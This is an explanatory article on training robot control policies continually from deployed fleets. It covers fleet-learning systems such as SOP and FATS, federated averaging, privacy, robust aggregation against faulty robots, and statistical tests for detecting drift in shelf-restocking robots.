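# Continual learning from deployed robot fleets versus fixed training before deployment

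## Training once before release and training from the fleet afterwards

A growing number of robots run on a control model that learned its behaviour from data, rather than on rules written by an engineer. The maker can train that model once, test it, install it on every robot and leave it unchanged. Alternatively, the maker can keep training the model after release. The working robots send recordings of what they did to a central computer, which uses them to adjust the model and sends the new version to every robot. Engineers call this fleet learning. It is meant to help robots keep up with a changing workplace, but their behaviour may come to differ from what was originally tested.

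Large companies now have to make this choice. Amazon runs FAR-1, a robot model with 62 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 500 of its robots and continually adds difficult cases to the model's further training, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots que ya funciona* (2026).

Shelf restocking is a good running example because shops change all the time and the job is close to commercial use. At a Føtex supermarket near Copenhagen, human operators have been guiding humanoid robots through the work since June 2026. The plan is for the robots to restock alone by early 2027, mostly at night (Africanews, *Denmark tests humanoid robots in supermarkets to help to ease staff workload*, 2026). The Japanese chain FamilyMart will start installing drink-restocking robots in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered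 drink restocking robots*.

### Policies and how they learn

A robot's policy is the trained model that maps what the robot senses, and its instruction, to actions. The shelf robot's policy takes in camera images, the current angles of the robot's joints and a sentence such as "put the oat milk on the second shelf", and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries them out and takes new images, and the policy computes the next sequence. A policy is frozen if its parameters do not change after release.

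An episode is one attempt at a task, such as moving a carton from the trolley to the shelf, recorded from start to end as observations, actions and an outcome. The outcome is often a single digit. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and defines a policy's reliability as its probability of scoring 1.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a large model trained on images and text from the internet, and further training teaches it to output robot actions, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) explains. The shelf robot's maker does not have to teach it what an oat milk carton looks like, because the internet data mostly covers that, but the data contains very little about how hard to squeeze the carton.

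Imitation learning is the usual way to supply the missing part. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the most common version. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. The model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next action, for example as a set of joint angles. Training compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, repeating this across all the recordings. Copying an expert's recorded actions in this way is also called behavioural cloning. Its great advantage is that the recordings come from the robot that will do the work, so they match what its body can do. It is also expensive, since every hour of data occupies a robot and a person.

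Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, and that its errors compound. Suppose the gripper closes slightly off centre and the carton tilts. If no demonstration included a tilted carton, the policy's next action is likely to be worse than the last.

In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The standard aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The reward can be very sparse. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 at every other moment. A robot may make hundreds of small motions to put a carton on a shelf, and a single reward at the end does not show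 which of them mattered. Many methods therefore train a second model, a value function, to estimate from any point in the episode how much reward is still to come. An action then gets credit to the extent that things go better after it than the value function predicted.

Trial and error also needs some successes to reinforce. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a robot that starts with random movements and might swing a hammer at a nail millions of times without driving it in. Developers can reward partial steps, such as touching or lifting the hammer, but this is laborious and transfers badly from one task to another. Human demonstrations are often an easier way to reach the point where some attempts succeed, so in practice imitation tends to come before trial and error.

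Pretraining and post-training follow the same sequence. Pretraining is broad initial training on large datasets, and post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or conditions. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, traces the two terms to language models, whose developers began to teach general language understanding first and then use more carefully chosen data, such as good conversations or code, to improve the final behaviour. Roboticists later adopted the terms. Amin and colleagues pretrain on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. In post-training, they repeatedly run the robot on one task, label the outcomes and train the model again.

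Pretraining gives a robot breadth. A household or shop also wants it to get one particular job right nearly every time, and *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training VLAs on a working fleet, assigns that proficiency to post-training. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) calls pretraining optional, since a VLA can learn from task data alone, and early fleets of robot arms did learn largely from scratch.

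Robots can learn by imitation or reinforcement either before or after release, so the choice of method does not determine whether training continues after release. For example, a fleet can keep learning purely by imitation, from the moments when a person takes over and corrects a robot.

### Four update regimes

A robot with a frozen policy can still adapt its behaviour and recover from mistakes during a task. If the shelf robot fumbles a carton, it can back off and try from another angle, but it may retain nothing from this by the next carton. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation that is local to the task, which disappears when the episode ends, from a persistent gain, which must benefit later, independent attempts. Only persistent changes count as updates here.

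Persistent changes can reach a robot under four regimes, counting the one in which they never do.

| Regime | Who holds the data | How often behaviour changes | What a safety assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen for life | The maker, who keeps the original training set | Never, as far as learning goes | One policy, once |
| Periodic retraining with numbered releases | The maker or operator, in a central store | At each release, typically weeks or months apart | Each numbered version before it goes out |
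| Continuous central updating pushed to all robots | The maker or operator, in a central store that grows as the robots work | Potentially many times a day | The updating process and the limits around it |
| Learning on each robot separately | Each robot, or the shop that owns it | At any time, and differently on each robot | The learning rule, its limits, and individual robots |

Periodic retraining is common in industry. Engineers collect recordings, train a new model away from the robots, test it, give it a version number and install it. The policy on each robot then stays fixed until the next release. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, said in early 2025 that it typically released upgraded models trained on more recent data about once a month.

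Continuous central updating removes the wait. In SOP, each robot uploads its episodes as it finishes them, a learner in the cloud trains on a mixture of this new experience and older demonstrations, and new parameters usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot switches to them only at a safe point, such as between episodes, so that the policy does not change while the arm is holding something. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of loop with 16 robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes one with 96. Because robots fetch updates at different times, they may run different versions of the shared policy for a while.

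When each robot learns by itself, robots that were identical when they left the factory gradually come to differ. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a design that would suit this approach, in which a small, fast-learning layer takes up new experience after deployment while the large base model beneath it stays frozen. Its reported growth stays within families of skills that the system already had. Local learning may appeal to a shopkeeper who does not want camera footage to leave the building, but it also means that a robot in Aarhus learns nothing from a mistake in Copenhagen. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists updating a whole fleet with data from one robot among the benefits of continuous learning. Wang and colleagues add that any single robot sees only a small part of the conditions the fleet encounters.

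The regimes differ most in what a safety assessor has to examine. A monthly release is a fixed, numbered file that test results can refer to. Under continuous updating, a policy that passed a test may be replaced within an hour, so the assessor has to judge the procedure that produces policies. The assessor also has to judge any safety functions, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, which must prevent harm whatever the policy does.

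### One year in the shop

Suppose the shelf robot starts work in January with a well-tested, frozen policy. In March a dairy replaces its matt cartons with glossy ones. In June the shop installs new lamps. By October the soft pads on the gripper have worn smooth. The policy has not changed, but the robot drops more cartons than it did in January.

A formula from Amin and colleagues shows where the loss can come from. They write the probability of a whole episode as a product:

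p(o₀) × ∏ π(aₜ | oₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

Here p(o₀) is the chance that the episode begins with a given observation, π(aₜ | oₜ) is the chance that the policy picks action aₜ when the robot observes oₜ, and p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) is the chance that this action leads to a given next observation. The sign ∏ multiplies the last two terms over all the steps of the episode. Freezing the policy fixes only π. The glossy cartons and new lamps change what the robot sees throughout the episode, which affects both p(o₀) and p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ). The smooth pads affect p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) because a squeeze that held a carton in January now lets it slide. The success rate is an average over episodes drawn from the whole product, so it can fall even if no parameter changes.

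It may not fall, since broad pretraining may have included shiny surfaces and many kinds of lighting, in which case the new lamps would do no harm. Worn pads are harder to handle because the image just before the grasp may look exactly as it did in January. The argument for learning after release rests largely on such changes. Wang and colleagues argue that homes and shops keep producing objects, layouts and rare failures that no fixed dataset covers, so developers should use deployment to improve the robots rather than treat it as the end of training.

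So the operator decides to update the policy, and runs into three problems.

Distribution drift is a change over time, away from the training data, in the situations a robot meets or in how it and its surroundings respond. The glossy carton changes what the robot sees, and the worn pad changes what its actions do. Updating the policy does not end drift, because the shop keeps changing while the engineers prepare the update. Drift also affects some robots more than others. If the new training data comes mainly from robots with worn pads, the updated policy may learn to squeeze harder, and a robot with fresh pads will then crush cartons it used to handle well.

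Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. It happens because old and new skills depend on the same parameters, so a change that helps a robot handle glossy cartons can make it worse at handling glass jars.

In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the ideal is to keep total error low across all tasks so far, including the current one, but at each step the developer has full data only for the current task. Training therefore lowers the error on that task, while the error on earlier tasks may rise. Forbidding large changes to the policy does not solve this, because a policy that hardly changes will not learn to handle the new cartons. Researchers call this a conflict between plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and stability, the retention of what the model has already learned. *Can Vision-Language-Action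 Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) describes the forgetting as unintentional. That makes it easy to miss in a shop, because if nobody asked for a change in how the robot handles jars, nobody may think to test it on jars again.

The remaining problem is renewed safety approval, or recertification. If a robot was approved in January, the approval relied on evidence about its January policy, and updating the parameters makes a different policy. Most of that evidence may still hold, but someone has to show that it does, because a small change in the parameters does not guarantee a small change in movement. Approval also depends on where the robot works. According to Africanews, Danish law would have to change before the Føtex robots could work autonomously among shoppers, which is one reason the trial keeps to night work and tasks away from customers.

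An operator who never updates the policy avoids forgetting and recertification but leaves drift uncorrected. Updating more often shortens the time the policy spends out of date, but each update can erase an old skill or cause an approval to lapse.

### How much is learned where

Makers periodically retrain most of the robot systems that people call fixed, so the terms "fixed" and "continual" do not clearly separate two kinds of robot in current practice. A policy that stays unchanged for a month and is then replaced is fixed only over short periods, such as a working day. Language models are also retrained periodically, and Hou and colleagues note that each new version of a deployed model risks eroding what earlier rounds of training established.

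The term "continual" is just as flexible. When Amazon built its Robin arm for handling parcels, the vision model sent images on which it had low confidence to human annotators, and their labels were added to the training set. In Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*, an Amazon manager calls this part of "continual learning". Another company could call the same procedure retraining. *Foundation Models in Robotics* defines continual learning only as acquiring skills or adapting step by step without complete retraining from scratch, so a monthly adjustment of an existing model qualifies.

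Most systems that learn continually from a fleet begin with a large pretrained model. SOP, Wang and colleagues' system and the system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* all begin with a pretrained VLA. The reasons are commercial as well as technical. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI: robots have to be of some use before anyone will deploy them, and getting them that far already takes a lot of data. Telexistence, a Japanese company with more than 300 robots at convenience-store chains, makes its robots useful enough to deploy by adapting VLAs to shop tasks with teleoperated demonstrations, according to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*.

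Developers therefore have to decide how much a robot should learn at each stage. For the shelf robot, pretraining could teach it to recognise a carton and reach for it, and demonstrations before release could teach it the shelves of one chain. The glossy packaging reaches every branch at about the same time, so it makes sense to train the whole fleet to handle it. Worn pads affect only the robot that has them, and replacing them may be the cheapest fix.

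## Collecting and pooling experience from working robots

If a dairy switches to glossy cartons, recordings from the first shelf-stocking robots to drop them could help every other robot in the grocery chain. The robots' maker has to collect those recordings from the shops, train on them and send back a better policy while the robots keep working. *SOP*, which the robot maker AgiBot presented in January 2026, is a useful example because its robots restocked grocery shelves and the paper covers every step of this process.

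### One trip around the loop

In SOP, each robot carries its own copy of the policy. When an episode ends, a program on the robot uploads the recording to cloud storage and posts a short notice in a queue. The central learner reads the notices and fetches recordings as it needs them. Because of the queue, robots never wait for the learner, and a brief network failure delays an upload without stopping work.

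The learner uses two data buffers. The offline buffer holds human demonstrations from before deployment and does not change. The online buffer starts empty and fills with the fleet's episodes, including periods when a person took over. Robots receive new versions of the policy so often that much of the online buffer is on-policy data, meaning data generated by the policy now in training, or nearly so. It includes the current policy's mistakes, such as tilted cartons, which rarely appear in demonstrations.

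The learner then needs a rule for mixing the two stores. SOP first gives every task equal weight, so that a task with many robots does not crowd out the others. Within each task, it sets the share of examples that come from the online buffer:

online share = exp(α × L_on) / (exp(α × L_on) + exp(L_off))

L_on and L_off are the average training losses on online and offline examples over the last 200 training steps. The loss measures how far the policy's predictions are from the recorded actions. The constant α is greater than 1, which increases the share of new data. For example, if α is 2, the online loss is 0.5 and the offline loss is 0.3, the online share is about 67%. If the policy learns to handle the new situations and the online loss falls to 0.1, the share drops to about 48%.

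SOP also keeps the share between 0.2 and 0.8, so at least a fifth of each task's examples come from the old demonstrations and at least a fifth from the fleet. These limits have no effect when losses are as small as those in the example, because the share reaches 0.8 only when α × L_on exceeds L_off by about 1.4.

The learner publishes new parameters every 25 training steps. It trains only the parts of the model that process images and produce actions, and leaves the language part frozen, which keeps each download to about 780 MB. Robots load each new version only between episodes, so no episode mixes the behaviour of two policies.

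Publishing policy updates more often does not always improve results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which uses a different training method, 16 robots learned to pack phones into boxes. The policy succeeded in 75.0% of tests when robots received updates every 100 training steps, 86.7% with updates every 500 steps and 80.0% with updates every 1,500. Robots collect data with an old policy when updates are far apart, but very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version.

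SOP's main experiment used ten two-armed robots, of which four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. After three hours of training with human interventions, one shared policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts on each kind of task. About 70% of the 40 products in the restocking test also came up in a typical training session, so the test was not entirely new to the policy.

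A separate restocking experiment varied the number of robots. The last column multiplies the time by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one but used 65% more robot time in total, so the SOP paper's description of this as near-linear scaling is generous. The larger fleet also ended with a better policy, perhaps because a policy trained on one robot adapts too closely to the quirks of one workstation. It is not yet known whether the trend continues far beyond four robots.

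SOP also reports that robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. These runs evaluated policies that had already been trained, so they are evidence that the policies keep working over long periods, not that learning stays stable for 36 hours. Wang and colleagues, who built their 16-robot system on SOP's infrastructure, likewise report learning sessions of a few hours.

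### What people have to supply

The fleet's recordings are of limited use without some human judgement about them. New demonstrations are the most labour-intensive form of this judgement, and the labour grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

Interventions concentrate that labour on the difficult moments. In HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), the method behind SOP's best results, a person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and hands control back afterwards. The policy then learns from the corrections. People may still do much of the work at first. In 978 phone-packing episodes from the intervention stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human operators controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded frames. In a later batch of 458 episodes, they did so for only 4.5%, though someone still had to watch the robot.

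The need to watch the robots may limit how far the method can scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* increased the number of robots while keeping collection time per robot constant. Intervention-based learning improved at first, then levelled off on phone charging and phone packing, and got worse on stool assembly. The paper suggests limited human attention and changes in the data as possible causes.

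A success-or-failure label for each episode takes the least effort to collect. After an initial stage with demonstrations and interventions, the same project trained only on the robots' own actions and these labels. Success on phone packing rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. With eight robots, however, the policy ended up worse than it started on both phone packing and stool assembly. A small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to learn from.

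Even with labels, people are still needed. Operators also monitored safety and reset the scene after each attempt, which for phone packing means taking a full box apart. In a shop, the robot can try again with the next carton on the trolley, without a reset. But a person still has to clean up a broken jar, and someone or something has to check that the oat milk ended up on the right shelf. The SOP paper names automatic detection of success as a way to reduce this work.

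### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

If a fleet has 100 robots and ten remote supervisors, software has to decide which robots get help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem. Each supervisor can help one robot at a time, either by steering it or by resetting it when it is stuck. Only steering produces training data, so the choice affects both the fleet's current output and its future policy.

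They score an allocation method by its return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots, and the reward counts completed tasks. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. If ten supervisors oversee 100 robots that complete 500 tasks using 99 units of human time, the result is 0.1 × 500 / 100 = 0.5. With 49 units, it is 1.0.

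Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score at each moment and sends available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help. The best-performing version put stuck robots first, then robots whose policy was uncertain, then robots at high risk of getting stuck. The software measured uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and checking how much their outputs differed.

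At the start of training, this version left stuck robots where they were instead of resetting them, because the policy was still poor and a robot would probably soon get stuck again. Supervisors spent the time steering other robots, which produced corrections to learn from.

With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, which were also simulated by computer programs, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test with four robot arms pushing blocks and two remote people, it beat the alternatives by only a small margin. (The SOP paper calls Fleet-DAgger simulation-only despite this test.) Hoque and colleagues suggest that variation in how people act inflates the uncertainty score. If people sometimes push a block from the left and sometimes from the top, and both work, the policy looks uncertain although it needs no help.

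Their model also assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled and can switch robots instantly, understanding each new situation perfectly. Real supervisors need time to work out what is happening after a switch, so the model probably overestimates how many robots one person can support.

### A working day with 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, describes a large fleet in operation in unusual detail. Its fault-tolerant asynchronous training system (FATS) connected 96 phone-packing robots at one site to six cloud servers. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch.

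Unlike SOP, FATS runs the policy in the cloud. Each robot sends about 0.45 MB of images, waits for a short sequence of actions and carries it out. The full recording of a typical episode is about 1.58 GB but is less urgent. FATS sends it separately, after an operator has labelled the episode, so that the upload does not delay the robot's next movement.

The fleet completed 9,834 episodes, or about 24 a minute. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were working, while the others were paused, for example for a reset. Of the 30 fault incidents, which affected 22 robots, 19 began with computing or network problems, nine with hardware such as joints or batteries, and two with robots that were not ready. The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours to these incidents, or 1.3% of the total. Most affected robots resumed quickly once the fault was over, but four that stopped at 17:17, when a computer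 ran out of memory, did not return that day.

A restart can also corrupt the data. Suppose a robot's control program crashes and restarts while the cloud is computing its next action. By the time the action arrives, the arm may be somewhere else. If the robot carried it out, it would perform an action meant for its earlier position, and the recording would pair that action with the wrong images without any error message. FATS labels every request and reply with the identity of the program that sent it, and discards replies meant for a program that has stopped.

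Robots in this fleet worked asynchronously. Each started its next episode when it was ready, and the learner trained on whatever had arrived. The alternative is to collect in rounds, with each policy update waiting for one episode from every robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* replays the day's recorded episodes and pauses under that rule and estimates that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes. A typical robot needed 4.1 minutes per cycle, but a typical round would have taken 9.3 minutes because it would have ended only when the slowest robot finished.

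Faults account for little of this loss. When the researchers replaced every fault-related pause with the robot's usual pause, the estimate rose to 42%. Replacing all pauses this way raised it to 78%. Long and irregular pauses between episodes therefore cause most of the loss, and even a fleet that never breaks down would lose a lot by waiting.

Restarting the whole system after each fault would also lose more working time as the fleet grew, because a larger fleet has more faults and each restart stops more robots. In the paper's simple model, with five-minute restarts, 96 robots would be available 81% of the time and 1,024 robots only 29%.

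Because the robots collected data asynchronously, they completed between 45 and 222 episodes each, and the pool contained far more experience from some than from others. A chain that wants its policy to work in every shop may have to correct for this imbalance, much as SOP balances its tasks.

### Sending parameters in place of recordings

The 96 robots had a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the cloud. At 1.58 GB per episode, the day's recordings come to roughly 15 terabytes, or about 160 GB per robot. That is more than most supermarkets could upload or most households would want to.

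Federated learning leaves the recordings where they are. Each site trains its own copy of the policy and sends back only the changed parameters. The basic method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current shared policy to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own recordings for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site returns its new parameters and the number of examples it used.
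4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to sites with more examples, and the next round begins.

Suppose two robots share a single parameter that starts at 1.0. The robot in Aarhus has 300 examples, and training moves its copy to 1.4. The robot in Copenhagen has 100 examples, and training moves its copy to 0.8. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of examples, (300 × 1.4 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = 1.25. Both robots continue from 1.25 in the next round. In a real policy, the same calculation updates billions of parameters at once.

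Whether sending parameters instead of recordings saves bandwidth depends on the size of the model. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasted terabytes of recordings a day with megabytes of parameters, but current VLAs are far larger. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured 7.24 GB per round for π0.5, a widely used VLA. Each site would upload 724 GB over 100 rounds, several times what one of the 96 robots recorded in a day.

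Sites can shrink the upload with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This cut the upload to 0.24 GB per round and left π0.5's success rate unchanged at 97.5% in simulation. But the success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model with much less pretraining, fell from 75.25% to 55.25%. Each site also needs a computer powerful enough to train the policy, which central training does not require.

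### When the average fits nobody

Averaging can fail even if every site has trained its own policy well. One reason is that the units in a neural network have no fixed order. Suppose one network uses its first unit to detect cartons and its second to detect jars, and another does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond weakly to both cartons and jars.

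Wang, Zhang and colleagues deal with this through policy merging, which reorders the units of separately trained policies to match as closely as possible before averaging the policies. Merging can happen once after training or repeatedly during it. Without the reordering, repeated merging is the same as federated averaging. They combined policies for 50 simulated tasks into one that performed well on nearly all of them.

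Mismatched unit order is less of a problem when sites start from the same pretrained VLA, but their models can still diverge during training. Duan and colleagues divided 40 simulated tasks among eight sites and compared federated averaging with ordinary training on pooled recordings. They then repeated the comparison at two and then three sites, where real SO-101 arms, a cheap and popular model, stacked coloured cubes.

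| Test | Averaged parameters | Pooled recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 91.0% | 96.75% |
| Simulation, SmolVLA | 75.25% | 90.0% |
| Real arms at two sites, π0.5 | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Real arms at three sites, π0.5 | 43.3% | 67.8% |

In simulation, the models with more pretraining needed only small changes to learn the tasks, so the versions trained at different sites stayed similar and averaging them still worked. SmolVLA had to change more, and its averaged model performed worse. Averaging did better than pooling recordings when the researchers swapped the positions of objects. π0.5 succeeded in 43.25% of those tests with averaging and 22.5% with pooling, possibly because averaging removes layouts that only one site's model has memorised.

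The results on real arms give reason not to rely on the simulated ones. The arms were all the same model, but their calibration differed. Recorded wrist rotations at two of the sites were about 102 degrees apart and did not overlap. If a level gripper corresponds to +51 degrees on one arm and −51 on the other, the average is 0, which is wrong for both. The averaged policy typically reached for the right cube but failed to grip it firmly or stack it precisely, as one would expect from this kind of error. Pooled training faces the same conflict, but it uses recordings from all the arms together, so the policy can probably learn to tell from the background or the joint readings which arm it is controlling. A site that trains alone has no recordings from other arms, so its policy cannot learn to tell them apart.

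Better averaging can help when sites differ only in their tasks. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls each site's parameters towards the shared policy during local training. It also keeps a running tally of each site's past differences from the shared policy, so if a parameter keeps ending up above the shared value, the next round pulls it down harder. In 160 real-robot trials covering four tasks, this policy succeeded 159 times, compared with 142 for plain averaging and 155 for training on pooled recordings.

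The federated version's narrow win over pooled recordings is weak evidence because it processed four times as many examples per training step. The tests also used an SO-101 arm with a different task assigned to each simulated site, so they provide little evidence about calibration. Duan and colleagues found no benefit from FedProx, an older method that uses a similar penalty without the tally and scored 94.25% in simulation, below plain averaging.

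Another option is to share only part of the policy and let each site keep the rest. This raised SmolVLA's success rate on each site's own tasks to 85.75%. But the policy on the server then scored zero, because its shared part had only ever worked with the private parts. A new site therefore could not use the policy as downloaded.

Li and colleagues also assume that every site takes part in every round. This brings back the problem of waiting for the slowest participant, which may be a shop whose computer is off or whose connection is down.

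### Privacy in homes and shops

A shelf robot's cameras record staff and shoppers along with cartons. A household robot may record children, letters and medicine. *FedVLA* (2025) notes that developers need recordings from users' homes to adapt a VLA to real conditions, but that these recordings often expose sensitive information.

Federated learning reduces this exposure because the recordings stay on site, but it does not guarantee privacy. The parameters change in response to the recordings, so someone who obtains an update may be able to infer something about what was recorded. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own method. A developer can limit what an update reveals by adding random noise to it, though this makes the policy perform somewhat worse. Developers can also encrypt each site's update so that the server can read only the total.

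Neither measure protects privacy when a person has to look through the robot's cameras. A remote supervisor who takes control of a robot in a kitchen sees the kitchen, and someone who labels the episode afterwards may see it too. A household could label its own episodes, but then the maker would have to trust those labels.

### One bad robot in the pool

When robots pool their experience, a fault in one can affect the whole fleet. A robot with a knocked camera may upload hundreds of misleading episodes before anyone notices. Wrong labels can also spread errors. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy imitates an episode only if it is labeled a success, so a wrong label can lead it to copy a failed attempt. A saboteur could mislabel episodes on purpose.

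Training rules differ in how they treat data that the policy predicts badly. SOP's formula draws more online data when the policy predicts it badly. This is sensible if the shop has changed, but faulty recordings are also hard to predict. The intervention stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead skips the examples with the highest losses in each training batch. The paper warns that a high loss does not prove that the recorded action was wrong. A skipped example may be a correct recording of something new to the policy, such as the first glossy carton.

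With pooled recordings, an engineer can watch suspicious episodes, delete them and retrain. Federated learning gives the engineer only parameters, which are much harder to inspect. Plain averaging also lets one faulty robot do great damage to the shared model. If five equally weighted robots propose changes of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 10 to a parameter, the average is 2.2, far from what the four healthy robots proposed.

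Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median of the five changes is 0.3. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives about 0.27. The server can also cap the size of any one robot's change.

These methods assume that most robots are sound and that unusual updates are suspect, but both assumptions can be wrong. If a bad software release affects most of the fleet, the median will be bad too. An attacker can send changes that each look normal but add up over many rounds. A robot that works properly may also send unusual updates because it is in the only shop with a walk-in freezer, and taking the median then discards experience that no other robot has. Calibration differences like those between the SO-101 arms make it even harder to tell faults from ordinary variation. Neither Duan and colleagues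 nor Li and colleagues included a faulty or malicious site in their tests, so their success rates don't show how well shared robot policies withstand one.

Privacy protection can also prevent the server from computing a median or spotting an outlier, because both require comparing individual updates. If encryption shows the server only the total of the updates, it cannot tell which robot sent an outlier.

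## Noticing when conditions have drifted

Recordings arrive from every shop all day, and most show nothing new. The maker has to find the robots whose conditions have changed and decide whether to respond.

### Four kinds of drift

Most kinds of drift change at least one term in the formula for an episode's probability: the chance of the first observation, of the policy's action, or of the next observation.

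| Kind of drift | What changes | Shelf robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | How often the robot meets each kind of observation; the right response stays the same | A dairy switches to glossy cartons |
| Changed correct action | Which action counts as right for the same observation and instruction | The chain now wants new cartons behind old ones |
| Changed dynamics | What happens next after the same action in the same situation | The gripper pads wear smooth, or cartons get heavier |
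| Drift the policy causes itself | The policy's choices, and therefore the situations it reaches | An updated policy reaches in from the side and meets unfamiliar views of the shelf |

A new shelving rule does not change any term in the formula. The cartons look the same and the arm moves as before, but episodes that used to count as successes are now failures. The maker cannot detect this from camera data, or from the success rate if the people labelling episodes do not know about the rule, so the chain has to tell the maker about it.

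Learning after release can itself cause drift, because each update changes the data that the next update will use. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) measures this effect in robots that try to help a person without being asked. In one condition, the robot only watched its user until the last five days, so its own actions did not affect the training data. In the other, it acted throughout. Net actions saved, the measure of the robot's usefulness, was 7.6% and 5.3% lower for two methods when the robot acted throughout. A third method, which included a continual-learning mechanism, did better in that condition, so self-caused drift is not always harmful.

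### Counting failures

The most direct way to detect harmful drift is to track the success rate. Suppose a shelf robot normally succeeds in 97% of episodes and worn pads reduce this to 94%, which doubles its failures. A standard formula gives the number of episodes needed to detect the drop:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.97 and p₁ is 0.94. Setting z₁ to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₀ to p₁. The test then requires about 257 episodes.

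In the 96-robot phone-packing fleet, a robot completed about 102 episodes in a day, so one robot would need two and a half days to supply 257 episodes. The whole fleet, at 24 episodes a minute, would need about eleven minutes, but that speed helps only if the drift affects the whole fleet. The same formula shows how a problem with one robot disappears in the fleet average. The last row uses an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for so few episodes.

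| What drifts | Record examined | Episodes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 robots, from 97% to 94% | Fleet average | 257 | 11 minutes |
| One robot, from 97% to 94% | That robot's own | 257 | 2.5 days |
| One robot, from 97% to 94% | Fleet average | About 1.85 million | About 188 working days |
| One robot, from 97% to 50% | Fleet average | About 7,900 | Most of a day |
| One robot, from 97% to 50% | That robot's own | 5 | About 20 minutes |

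If one robot's success rate drops from 97% to 94% in a fleet of 100, the fleet average only falls from 97% to 96.97%. Even a robot that fails half the time lowers the average by about half a percentage point. In that robot's own record, two failures in five episodes are strong evidence of a drop, because a robot with a 97% success rate has less than a 1% chance of failing twice or more in five attempts.

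The maker therefore needs a separate record for each robot, and also one for each site, because new lamps affect every robot in a shop. Four robots in one shop would together supply 257 episodes in about two-thirds of a day.

If the maker tests 96 healthy robots with a 5% false-alarm rate each, it should expect about five false alarms per round. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the fleet near 5% requires a much stricter test for each robot, which needs roughly 640 episodes instead of 257, or more than six days.

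The formula also holds only if someone looks at the result once, after the last episode. Checking after every episode and stopping at the first bad result raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. Sequential tests and control charts allow for repeated checking. One common chart, the cumulative sum, would add 0.693 to a running score for each failure in this example and subtract 0.031 for each success, with a minimum score of zero, so about 22 successes cancel one failure. At a 97% success rate the score tends to drift back to zero, while at 94% it tends to climb until it crosses an alarm level.

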